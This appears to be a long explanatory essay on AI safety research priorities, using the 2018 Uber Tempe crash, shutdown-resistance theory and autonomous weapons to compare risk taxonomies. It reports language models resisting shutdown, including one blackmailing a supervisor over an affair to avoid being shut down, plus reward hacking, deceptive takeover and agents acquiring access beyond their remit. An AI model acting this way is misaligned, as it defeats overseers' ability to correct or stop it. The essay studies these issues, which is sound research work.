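On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. An employee, whom Uber called the operator, sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents.

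The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of Herzberg | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still, or driving along the next lane |
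| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency begins |
| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Alert sounds; car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Operator turns the wheel |

Uber's software used an object's type and earlier positions to predict where it would go, but discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of which seemed to be standing still. The software also did not account for pedestrians intending to cross outside a crosswalk.

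Uber knew that people jaywalked. Its operator training covered jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

### Why the car did not brake

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required the car to decelerate at more than 7 meters per second squared, or the deceleration to increase faster than 5 meters per second cubed. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second. Uber wanted the delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

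If braking within those limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 meters from Herzberg when the emergency began. If it had braked at 7 meters per second squared from that moment, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. But under the second limit, the brakes needed more than a second to reach that rate, so the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay would have done little without also relaxing that limit, and Uber later made both changes.

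The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber told investigators that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and that the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research group, Thatcham Research, got broadly similar results with a real car and a dummy. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and ran the two systems together, so engineers could solve the conflict.

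### The person on the loop

With the factory brake off and Uber's own brakes limited, the operator was the main protection. Her phone records show it was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down toward where she had put it. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react.

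The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor safety practices, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The agency does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

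The operator broke a clear rule against using a phone, and she chose to watch television. But people are also bad at the job Uber gave her. People who supervise a machine pay less attention when it rarely fails, and then miss the failures that do occur, a problem researchers call automation complacency. Suppose a car needs its operator to intervene once every 1,000 miles, and she misses 5% of those moments. That makes one missed failure every 20,000 miles. If engineers make the car ten times more reliable, but the operator relaxes and misses half of the failures, there is still one missed failure every 20,000 miles.

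Uber had also weakened its supervision. Until the autumn of 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. Other companies, such as the General Motors affiliate Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019). Uber filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings. After the crash, it brought back the second person and installed a camera system that warns operators when they look away for several seconds.

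### Was competition to blame?

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) traces the crash to pressure on Uber's engineers. In this account, the engineers turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. A new chief executive was reportedly considering whether to cut the self-driving unit, and the staff felt they had to impress him. More or better engineers might have helped, but the pressure to take risks would have remained, which makes the crash an example of structural risk.

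The NTSB's findings, published nine months later, give false alarms and radar interference as the technical reasons for the braking design. The two explanations are compatible, because a car that brakes hard for no reason is both dangerous in traffic and embarrassing in a demonstration. An engineer worried about either would have made the same choice.

The later findings do weaken another part of the argument. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the car detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, and so play down the car's vision as a cause. The car detected something 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it did not register her as fully in its path until 1.2 seconds before. Uber's own simulation suggests that its September 2018 software, which kept track of an object when the object's classification changed, would have braked more than four seconds before the impact.

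Uber's removal of the second operator is better evidence of commercial pressure, since the company said this allowed it to put more test cars on the road. But Cruise kept two people in its cars while working in the same market, so competition may have made using one operator attractive, but it did not force Uber to do so.

### What each heading would have caught

Verification would probably have caught nothing, because the car recorded no sensor or system failures, and the delay, the braking limits and the late alert all worked as Uber had designed them. Engineers could have proved that the software matched its design, and Herzberg would still have died. Security would not have helped either, since nobody had tampered with the car.

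A review of validity had the best chance of catching the system's faults. Two of the assumptions φ were false, namely that people would cross the road only at crosswalks and that the operator would react to an emergency without a warning. Uber had evidence against the first. The requirement ψ was also faulty because it allowed the car to slow gradually when a crash was certain.

Someone working on control would have looked at the handover. The operator had one second to take over but did not know that it had started, and she heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Even a driver with her hands over the wheel could have done very little in that time.

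In the short-term agenda, verification, validity and security each cover a source of failure: a program that departs from its design, a design that departs from what people need, or an intruder. Control, by contrast, covers remedies for use after something has failed. The Tempe crash therefore belongs under both validity and control, because Uber's design put Herzberg in danger and the planned human intervention failed.

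The question for control, "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?", assumes that the same person builds the system and fixes it. In Tempe, engineers had built the system, and an employee in the driver's seat had to fix it within seconds. This arrangement lets blame pass from the people who made a mistake to the person they hired to catch it. The operator's part in the crash was negligence, in a job that Uber had made harder. It was neither builder error nor misuse, because she was an authorized user and was not using the car to hurt anyone.

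### When the system has a reason to avoid the switch

Nothing in Uber's software would have led the car to stop the operator from taking the wheel. In the long-term agenda, Russell and colleagues consider systems that might resist such intervention, because avoiding interruption is "a natural subgoal" of finishing a task. Trying to control such a system can then provoke harmful behavior as well as fail to prevent harm.

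Suppose that finishing the task is worth 10 points to the system and being shut down is worth 0. There is a 30% chance that people will press the off switch, and disabling the switch costs 1 point. The system can expect

- 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points if it leaves the switch alone;
- 10 − 1 = 9 points if it disables the switch.

A system that maximizes its score disables the switch. It needs no fear of death, and no one has to have programmed it to protect itself. In general, let *V* be the value of finishing, *S* the value of being shut down, *p* the chance of shutdown and *c* the cost of disabling the switch. Disabling pays whenever

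*p* × (*V* − *S*) > *c*.

With these values, any chance of shutdown above 10% is enough.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad finds two gaps in the usual argument for shutdown resistance. The first is that a system may have other goals that favor leaving the switch alone, such as respect for what people want. If disabling the switch against people's wishes loses the system a further *w* points, it can expect 9 − *w* from doing so, and it leaves the switch alone once *w* is greater than 2. The argument does not establish how large *w* will be. The second gap concerns extreme cases, because to show that people could not stop a system from causing a human catastrophe, the argument must cover situations in which the system's actions lead to one, and a catastrophe would defeat many of the goals a system might have.

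Thorstad is right that the conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. But his reply makes safety depend on the builders setting *w* high enough, and the more finishing is worth, the higher *w* must be. If finishing is worth 100 points instead of 10, *w* has to exceed 29. The builders would also have to define what counts as disabling the switch, which is a problem of validity.

### Paying the system to accept shutdown

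Given the formula, a simple repair is to set *S* equal to *V*. If the system receives 10 points when people shut it down, it no longer has a motive to resist, because it can expect 10 points for leaving the switch alone, whether or not anybody presses it, and still only 9 for disabling it.

Nate Soares and colleagues examined this approach in *Corrigibility* (2015), which the priorities document cites. They required a corrigible system to do more than not resist correction. In Thorstad's summary, it tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

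The reward for shutdown is hard to set. If it were 12 points instead of 10, the system would gain from being shut down and might alarm people into pressing the switch. A fixed reward of 10 creates the same problem if the task goes badly and continuing is now worth only 5 points on average. Soares and colleagues therefore studied a reward that always equals what the system would have expected to get by continuing. This idea, known as utility indifference, came from the researcher Stuart Armstrong.

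Even a perfectly matched reward gives the system no incentive to keep the switch working. Suppose the switch breaks. The system's expected score is 10 points if it ignores the fault and 9.9 if it repairs it, so it ignores the fault. If it could gain half a point on its task by using a part from the switch, it would take the switch apart. It also has no incentive to fit a switch to any new system it builds. Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they had considered met all of their conditions.

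In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a more general result, which Thorstad sets out. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. Given six assumptions about its preferences and planning, the agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects after one. Only an agent with no preference between the two avoids both results. The repair that compensates the agent aims for this by making the two outcomes worth the same to it. Thornley instead proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it does not rank the two outcomes at all.

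One of the six assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. In the example above, this means *w* is zero. Thorstad notes that some natural replies reject this assumption. He compares the case to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. An agent that prefers to carry on may likewise stop when asked. He also warns that the technical solutions proposed so far make systems perform worse, and that a builder needs to know how serious the danger is before deciding whether to accept that loss of performance.

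### The off-switch game

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* includes the question of whether a system's uncertainty could act as a safety mechanism. Russell took up a version of this idea with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot is designed to satisfy a person's preferences but is uncertain exactly what they are. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide.

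Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 70% chance of being worth 10 points to the person and a 30% chance of doing 20 points of damage. If it acts at once, it can expect 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. If it switches itself off, it earns 0. If it waits, and the person knows which plans are good, she will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the robot can expect 0.7 × 10 = 7 points. The robot therefore keeps the switch working without any extra reward for accepting shutdown, because it can learn from the person's decision whether its plan is good.

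This depends on how reliable the person is and how uncertain the robot is. If the person makes the wrong decision in a fraction *e* of cases, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 7 − 13*e* points, which is better than acting at once as long as she errs less than about 46% of the time. If the robot becomes 95% sure that the plan is good, acting at once is worth 8.5 points and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*, so the robot should wait only if she errs less than about 10% of the time. A robot that is completely sure gains nothing by waiting.

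People would need the switch most when the robot is very confident but wrong, which is when this robot has the least reason to wait for them. The game also assumes that the person is paying attention, which the operator in Tempe was not. It still answers the 2015 agenda better than the payment does, because it gives the robot a positive reason to keep the switch working. The robot has that reason only while it remains uncertain, and only if its goal really is to serve the person.

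### Acquiring resources

Acquiring resources is a second natural subgoal, and Russell and colleagues count safety from disruption as one of those resources. A related term, "stabilization", means that an agent's actions make its surroundings suit it better over time. A person does this harmlessly by always putting the keys in the same place. A powerful system could do it by removing anything that might interfere with its work, including people who might change its instructions.

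One way to limit this is to give a system "domestic" goals, whose consequences are limited in scope. Another is to make it discount the future steeply, which the grants survey suggests for managing the incentives of an untrusted AI. Suppose a system can earn 1 point a day from now on, or spend ten days acquiring resources and then earn 2 points a day. If each day counts for 99% as much as the day before, acquiring resources first is worth about 1.8 times as much as starting work immediately. At 90%, it is worth only about 0.7 times as much, so the system starts work immediately.

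Such a system would also neglect honest investments that are slow to produce benefits, so it would be a poor choice for a long research project. It might still grab resources that would benefit it within a day. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* leaves open how general the underlying danger is, including whether a system would, for most goals, try to control a region of space whose radius grows at a steady rate.

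### Shutdown experiments

When Russell and colleagues wrote, researchers could study shutdown resistance only in theory and in very simple systems. By 2025 they could test it on language models. In one experiment, Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

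Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a larger test on thirteen models, which Thorstad calls the most comprehensive to date. Each model worked through a list of math problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, it received a notice that the next use of the command would start a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the test, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

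The researchers had told those models to finish the problems but had not told them to accept the shutdown. When they added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when they made clear that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the work. It fell to 2% only when they told the model that shutdown had priority over "literally any other instruction."

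Schlatter and colleagues conclude that shutdown resistance can arise in some leading models and be hard to remove. Thorstad draws a much weaker conclusion because the test involved no serious harm, it was one study of one task, and most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models. He also cites a follow-up by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. When they explained to three models that they could allow the shutdown by continuing to run the usual command, the resistance disappeared.

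Resistance also disappeared when Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. This is the strongest evidence against a wish to survive, since a model with that wish should have resisted more. The results fit better with models that were trying to finish their work under conflicting instructions. If so, the fault lay largely in the instructions, which is a problem of validity and the responsibility of the people who wrote them.

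The 2015 argument predicts that a system will avoid shutdown when shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, even if it has no wish to survive. The first round of results seems to fit this prediction. The follow-up shows that clear instructions can override the tendency in those models and on that task, but it does not show what a model would do if it had a strong reason to disobey, as Claude 4 seemed to have in the email experiment.

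Even a 2% rate of resistance, if it held outside the laboratory, would leave about 20 of every 1,000 copies of a model working after someone tried to shut them down. An operator could still cut the power to a computer she controls, but stopping the copies gets harder once they have acquired passwords and access to other people's machines, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

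## Autonomous weapons: harm done by an authorized user

A system that its operators can always correct and shut down can still do great harm, because it also follows orders from an owner with bad intentions. Suppose an interior ministry buys a thousand small armed drones that can search for people who match a description and kill them. The software meets its specification, nobody has hacked it, and every drone lands when an officer recalls it. The ministry sends the drones to kill the organizers of a protest movement.

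The strict case, in which a fully autonomous weapon targets humans directly, is still hypothetical. In August 2026, Al-Monitor (2026) reported that, according to experts, nobody had confirmed such a use. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said at the same time that autonomous weapons were already on the battlefield. Both can be true because these weapons may target vehicles or incoming missiles.

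### A weapon that works

The drones do what their specification requires, so verification has succeeded. Security has not failed either, because it concerns unauthorized parties and the ministry owns the drones. Its officers can recall them at any time, so they have not lost control.

Good engineering even helps the ministry. Proofs make the drones less likely to crash, and strong security stops the protesters from taking them over. If the drones are corrigible, the ministry can also easily switch them to the new mission, even if it bought them to patrol a border.

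Validity is harder to rule out. Russell and colleagues apply it to systems that behave in ways "we find highly undesirable", and the protesters would certainly find this behavior undesirable. If "we" includes them, an engineer who asks "Did I build the right system?" has to answer no. The role the document gives ethicists supports this broad reading of "we".

But all four headings are for systems that fail to perform "as desired", and these drones perform as their owner desires. The remedy for a validity failure, a better requirement ψ, doesn't fit either. The vacuum cleaner's owner would welcome one because she wants a clean floor, but the ministry would reject a ψ that forbade attacks on unarmed people and would look for another supplier.

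### Where the document puts weapons

Russell and colleagues discuss autonomous weapons mainly under law and ethics. They ask whether such weapons can comply with humanitarian law, which requires attackers in war to tell fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Some organizations want a ban, so Russell and colleagues also ask whether autonomy could be defined precisely enough for a ban and whether the ban could be enforced. If the weapons remain legal, armies will have to fit them into the chain of command, and someone will have to decide who is liable and what counts as "meaningful human control".

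The magazine version's discussion of humanitarian law cites an article about institutions created by environmental treaties. The article may have been cited because its title begins with the word "Autonomous".

The question about humanitarian law covers two different failures. A drone that mistakes a farmer for a fighter cannot comply with the law, but better engineering could correct that mistake. It could not correct the second failure, in which a commander sends a drone after farmers and the attack breaks the law even though the drone can tell them from fighters.

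Weapons come up twice more, in the computer science section. Russell and colleagues name them, along with vehicles and trading systems, as a reason for the growing interest in systems that "robustly behave as intended". In the part on control, they suggest keeping a human in or on the loop of some weapons. Both passages concern a weapon that might not do what its owner intends, and neither discusses the possibility that the owner's intentions are harmful.

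In January 2015, Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence research call* welcomed the document's inclusion of autonomous weapons as an "interdisciplinary research priority" and noted that Heather Roff had spoken on the subject at the San Juan conference. It also reported the Future of Life Institute's plans for the $10 million that Elon Musk had just donated for research grants. Most would go to AI researchers, and the rest to AI-related work in other fields, including economics, law, ethics and policy.

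### What changed between January and December

Russell and colleagues revised the passage on weapons during 2015. In January they asked how to fit autonomous weapons into the chain of command so that "responsibility and liability be distributed". By December they wanted responsibility and liability to "remain associated with specific human actors". The January wording also appears in the grants survey and in CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, a news report on the open letter.

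"Distributed" can mean that each person gets a proper share of the responsibility, or that so many people share it that nobody is held accountable. The later wording rules out the second meaning, and also rules out blaming the weapon.

It doesn't guarantee that the right person is held responsible. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and an army could likewise blame a junior officer who had a few seconds to approve a strike. In the case of the ministry's drones, the minister gave the order and is easy to identify as responsible, but would be hard to prosecute if the minister also controls the courts.

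By December, Russell and colleagues had also added a question: "Would such weapons become the tool of choice for oppressors or terrorists?" Neither the January text nor *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* contains it. It is the only sentence in any of these texts that refers to people who want to use such weapons to do harm.

An oppressor may own the weapon lawfully, while a terrorist has usually stolen it or bought it illegally. The word "unauthorized" in the definition of security could cover the theft, but it hardly covers the thief's later use of a weapon that works as designed.

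### The weapons letter of July 2015

The new question may have come from a second open letter, which appeared between the two versions. Stuart Russell and the AI researcher Toby Walsh announced it at a conference in Buenos Aires in late July 2015. According to Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015), the Future of Life Institute helped organize the letter, and more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers had signed it by July 29. GBH's *Researchers warn against autonomous weapons arms race* (2015) credits Russell with the idea.

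The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warns that if one major military power pushes ahead with autonomous weapons, an arms race is "virtually inevitable". The weapons need no rare or costly materials, so they would become cheap and common, and the black market would supply them to terrorists, warlords and "dictators wishing to better control their populace". The signatories considered them ideal for assassinations, "subduing populations" and killing members of a particular ethnic group. They called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control".

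Two of the document's three authors worked on a letter about terrorists and dictators a few months before a question about terrorists and oppressors appeared in their article. The letter may well have prompted the question, but there is no direct evidence of this. The letter does not mention the priorities document, and the article does not explain the revision.

The magazine version cites *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report by Bonnie Docherty, which had already warned that repressive rulers could use such weapons on their own people without fearing that their troops would turn against them. A reviewer or a colleague could just as easily have suggested the addition.

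An oppressor might prefer these weapons to soldiers for the reason Docherty gives. Suppose a ruler needs 100 soldiers to attack a crowd, and each has a 2% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%, and that soldier might also warn the crowd or later testify. If three technicians can launch drones instead, each with the same 2% chance of refusing, the chance of a refusal falls to about 6%.

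Meaningful human control therefore offers some protection against misuse even when the system works as designed, because each person who must approve an attack might refuse. The protection disappears if one loyal officer can approve a thousand attacks with one command, so a definition of meaningful control would have to limit how many weapons one person may supervise.

It also limits what the letter's ban could achieve. If the ministry has enough loyal officers to choose and approve each target, its drones are under meaningful human control and the ban does not apply, even though the ministry would still be killing protesters. The signatories expect the weapons to spread because they are cheap to make from ordinary materials, which would also make the ban difficult to enforce.

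The letter assigns responsibility differently from the four headings. It compares AI researchers with chemists and biologists, most of whom have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons. A researcher who builds an autonomous weapon well has made no verification or validity error, but the letter treats the decision to build it as wrong because the builder could foresee who would end up using it.

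### Harms that need neither a fault nor a villain

The weapons passage also raises the question of whether autonomous weapons would "reduce political aversion to conflict". According to the July letter, this could happen because a government that sends machines loses fewer of its own soldiers, which is good in itself but makes the decision to fight easier.

Suppose a war kills 1,000 people on each side, and a country fights one such war in a generation. Autonomous weapons cut its losses to 200 per war, and the country now fights four wars in a generation. Its losses fall from 1,000 to 800, so its voters may be satisfied, but its opponents' losses rise from 1,000 to 4,000 and total deaths from 2,000 to 4,800. Every weapon worked, and the government may have had a lawful reason for each war. Later writers would call this a structural risk.

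The economics part of the short-term agenda is mostly about harms of this kind. Russell and colleagues expect that automation may push incomes "further towards a power law", a distribution in which a few people receive a very large share. Under the simplest power law, the richest 1% receive 0.01^(1 − 1/α) of all income, where a smaller α means more inequality. At α = 2 they receive 10%, and at α = 1.5 about 22%. Russell and colleagues add that the disparity may fall along lines of race, class and gender. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* gives a mechanism for the concentration. Software costs little to copy and sells worldwide, so one winner can take most of a market. The survey also notes that new firms can enter such markets more cheaply, which works against this concentration.

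Similarly, each employer who replaces staff with a machine may be acting lawfully and sensibly, but the people who lose their jobs are still worse off. Russell and colleagues point to links between unemployment and unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation. They want research on education, taxes, minimum wages and a basic income, none of which would change the machines.

Loss of privacy can belong to either group. Russell and colleagues ask how the right to privacy should apply when AI can interpret surveillance video, phone calls and emails. A secret police force that uses AI to find dissidents in these records is misusing it. If thousands of shops and employers each collect a little data for ordinary purposes, people can lose their privacy without any single culprit.

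| Concern in the short-term agenda | What goes wrong | Later label |
|---|---|---|
| "Accidental" battles or wars | Weapons start or widen a fight that nobody ordered | Accident |
| Oppressors or terrorists | The user wants to do harm | Misuse |
| Less political aversion to conflict | Governments find war easier to choose | Structural |
| Unemployment and inequality | Many lawful decisions add up to a loss | Structural |
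| Loss of privacy | A user spies, or many users collect data | Misuse or structural |

The weapons passage alone covers all three kinds of harm, years before the labels for them became common. Russell and colleagues sorted the technical failures by cause, but they did not sort the questions in this passage that way.

### Did the document overlook misuse?

A critic can make a good case that the research priorities neglected harm done by an authorized user. In January 2015 the weapons passage had no question about an owner who wants to do harm, and by December it had one sentence on the subject. The document proposes no research topic to follow up that sentence, though it proposes several for bugs and badly chosen rewards. Its long-term agenda leaves out law. Three years later, a group of researchers devoted a long report to the malicious use of AI.

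The defense is that Russell and colleagues gave the problem to lawyers and policymakers because engineers cannot solve it. A drone might lawfully kill a gunman who is shooting at a crowd but not a protester, and the difference can depend on who is in danger, what the law permits and who gave the order. A drone cannot reliably determine whether its government is legitimate. One built to try would sometimes fail to carry out its officers' orders, which research on control aims to prevent. Its builders would have to make a political decision about whose judgment prevails.

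Some of the text supports this defense. Russell and colleagues call for legal experts and political scientists as well as computer scientists. The January version already included the question about surveillance and privacy, so it at least partly covered abuse by an authorized user. By December they had also added how policies "might be enacted" to their policy questions.

Engineers could help enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, and the defense goes too far if it implies otherwise. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software. Inspecting the hardware alone therefore could not show whether a country was obeying a ban, and a software update could convert a whole fleet overnight. Engineers could work on ways to inspect the software, or on tamper-proof records that link every strike to the officer who ordered it. Russell and colleagues include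 "verifiability of compliance" among the criteria for a good policy, but they list no corresponding research topic under computer science.

The criticism that "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" overlooked misuse is fair for the long term but too harsh for the short term, where the paper put misuse in a sensible place, though it said little about it.

### The talks in late 2026

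Lawyers and policymakers had made limited progress by November 2026. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. Farge (2026) reported for Reuters, in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

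The conference ended in Geneva on November 21 with a compromise. A group of government experts has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026, and 163 states had backed a call for negotiations the month before. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. Max Tegmark complained that states were content "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year", according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

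The experts must still work out which weapons states could prohibit and which they could only regulate, a question similar to one Russell and colleagues asked in 2015. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects and those that directly target people. The ministry's drones are entirely predictable, but they would fall under the ban on targeting people, whoever owned them. But a rule within this convention might not protect the protesters, because the convention applies to armed conflicts, including civil wars in states that have accepted a 2001 amendment. It excludes riots and other internal disturbances.

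## How accident and misuse became the usual labels

By 2019 an analyst would probably have classed the ministry's drones as misuse and the vacuum cleaner as an accident. Researchers arrived at these labels over about four years, in a series of papers that sorted much the same dangers in different ways. Several of these researchers had commented on the priorities document or received money from the Future of Life Institute.

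### Five classes of risk

Tom Dietterich and Eric Horvitz both gave feedback on the priorities document. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, published in Communications of the ACM in 2015, they urged computer scientists to concentrate on five classes of near-term risk, four of which closely match the document's headings.

| Class of risk | Example | Nearest part of the priorities document |
|---|---|---|
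| Bugs | A programming error in AI software | Verification |
| Cybersecurity | An attacker alters a system's training data | Security |
| "Sorcerer's Apprentice" | A car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible drives at 125 mph | Validity |
| Shared autonomy | A pilot takes over from an autopilot and misunderstands the situation | Control |
| Socioeconomic impacts | Automation holds down wages while the economy grows | Economics |

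Dietterich and Horvitz name cases in which people "failed to correctly instruct the AI system" after the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot make it stop. Their example is a car passenger. The research priorities document's question for validity, "Did I build the right system?", does not apply to the passenger, who did not build the car. Dietterich and Horvitz still give most of the work to the builder, who should make a car that considers what passengers probably mean and asks when it is unsure.

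Dietterich and Horvitz also treat control as a source of danger, whereas Russell and colleagues present control research as a way to help people correct a system that has gone wrong. Dietterich and Horvitz point to airline accidents in which handing control to the pilot caused confusion, because a pilot who has not been paying close attention doesn't know in detail what the aircraft is doing.

Their list doesn't cover people using AI to hurt others. Their cybersecurity class covers attacks on AI systems and otherwise mentions AI only as a defense. The priorities document, by contrast, had predicted that attackers would use AI too.

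### Cause crossed with timing

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted systems by how they become dangerous. He combined four causes with two periods, before and after deployment, to get eight pathways. The Future of Life Institute partly funded the work.

| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
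| On purpose | An army builds a robot soldier | A hacker corrupts a safe system, or a user orders it to commit a crime |
| By mistake | The designers give the system the wrong goals | The system mishears a command |
| Environment | People run an AI they found in a signal from space | A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory |
| Independently | A self-improving system develops its own goals | A system pretends to be harmless until it can take over |

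Yampolskiy cites the priorities document and the grants survey under "By mistake", where he describes the worry about a system that "doesn't match our original desired formal properties or has unwanted behaviors". This wording combines the document's definitions of verification and validity. He also counts a system's resistance to correction, the document's long-term concern under control, as a design mistake. He puts hacking under "On purpose". By November 2015, he had therefore placed verification, validity and control under "By mistake" and security under "On purpose".

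His table also puts an authorized user who orders a system to do something illegal in the same cell as a hacker who corrupts it, so the classification no longer depends on who had permission to use the system.

Yampolskiy considers deliberately malevolent AI the most dangerous kind because a malicious designer can also build in every other type of fault. This shows only that a malicious designer can do at least as much harm as a careless one. The risk also depends on how many designers are malicious and how capable they are, and he estimates neither. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), he repeated the ranking and added that deliberate acts and engineering mistakes were both much more likely to cause trouble than the self-aware, rebellious machine of the movies.

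Yampolskiy's "By mistake" category includes an AI that the Islamic State designs and implements correctly to enforce its law, because people in the West would consider it malevolent. This placement is odd, since the AI's builders would say they had made no mistake. The ministry's drones raise the same problem, and Yampolskiy concedes that many of his cases fit more than one category.

The table was still in use in 2024, when *The AI risk repository*, a database of AI risks collected from other publications, took it as the starting point for a classification by cause. Its compilers chose the table partly because it was simple and widely cited. In their example, a person generates fake news with a language model for political gain, so the harm is caused on purpose and after deployment.

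### Accidents with a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and four colleagues gave the word "accident" its technical definition, which is unintended harmful behavior that can arise when an AI system is poorly designed. Most of the six worked at Google Brain or OpenAI, and they wanted to discuss safety without relying on speculation about superintelligence. They sorted accidents by where the design process goes wrong and used an office-cleaning robot to illustrate them.

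| What goes wrong | Research problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| The objective is wrong | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster |
| The objective is wrong | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no messes |
| Checking the true objective costs too much to do often | Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's cellphone along with the candy wrappers |
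| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| The objective is right but learning goes wrong | Distributional shift | Use habits it learned in an office on a factory floor |

The vacuum cleaner that dumps its own dirt is a clear case of reward hacking. The robot that learned to clean only the edges of rooms is a case of distributional shift, where conditions in use differ from those in training. Russell and colleagues had left it unclear whether a learner's mistakes belonged under verification or validity, and Amodei and colleagues gave them their own category. This was an improvement, because a robot can learn the wrong behavior even when its objective is right, and changing the objective won't fix that.

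The remedies they discuss are for engineers to carry out. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for moving a box and loses half a point per step. The direct route takes 5 steps and breaks a vase, while the way around takes 7. The robot breaks the vase because the direct route earns 7.5 points and the way around earns 6.5. An engineer could subtract 2 points for every object that is not as it was at the start. Both routes then lose 2 points for the moved box, and the direct route loses another 2 for the broken vase. The robot now goes around, because that route earns 4.5 points and the direct route earns 3.5.

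But if somebody carries a chair into the room, that is a change too, and the robot has a reason to push the chair out again. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The chair would have arrived anyway, so the robot isn't penalized for it. "Doing nothing" is hard to define, though, since a robot that suddenly stops while holding a heavy box may drop it on someone.

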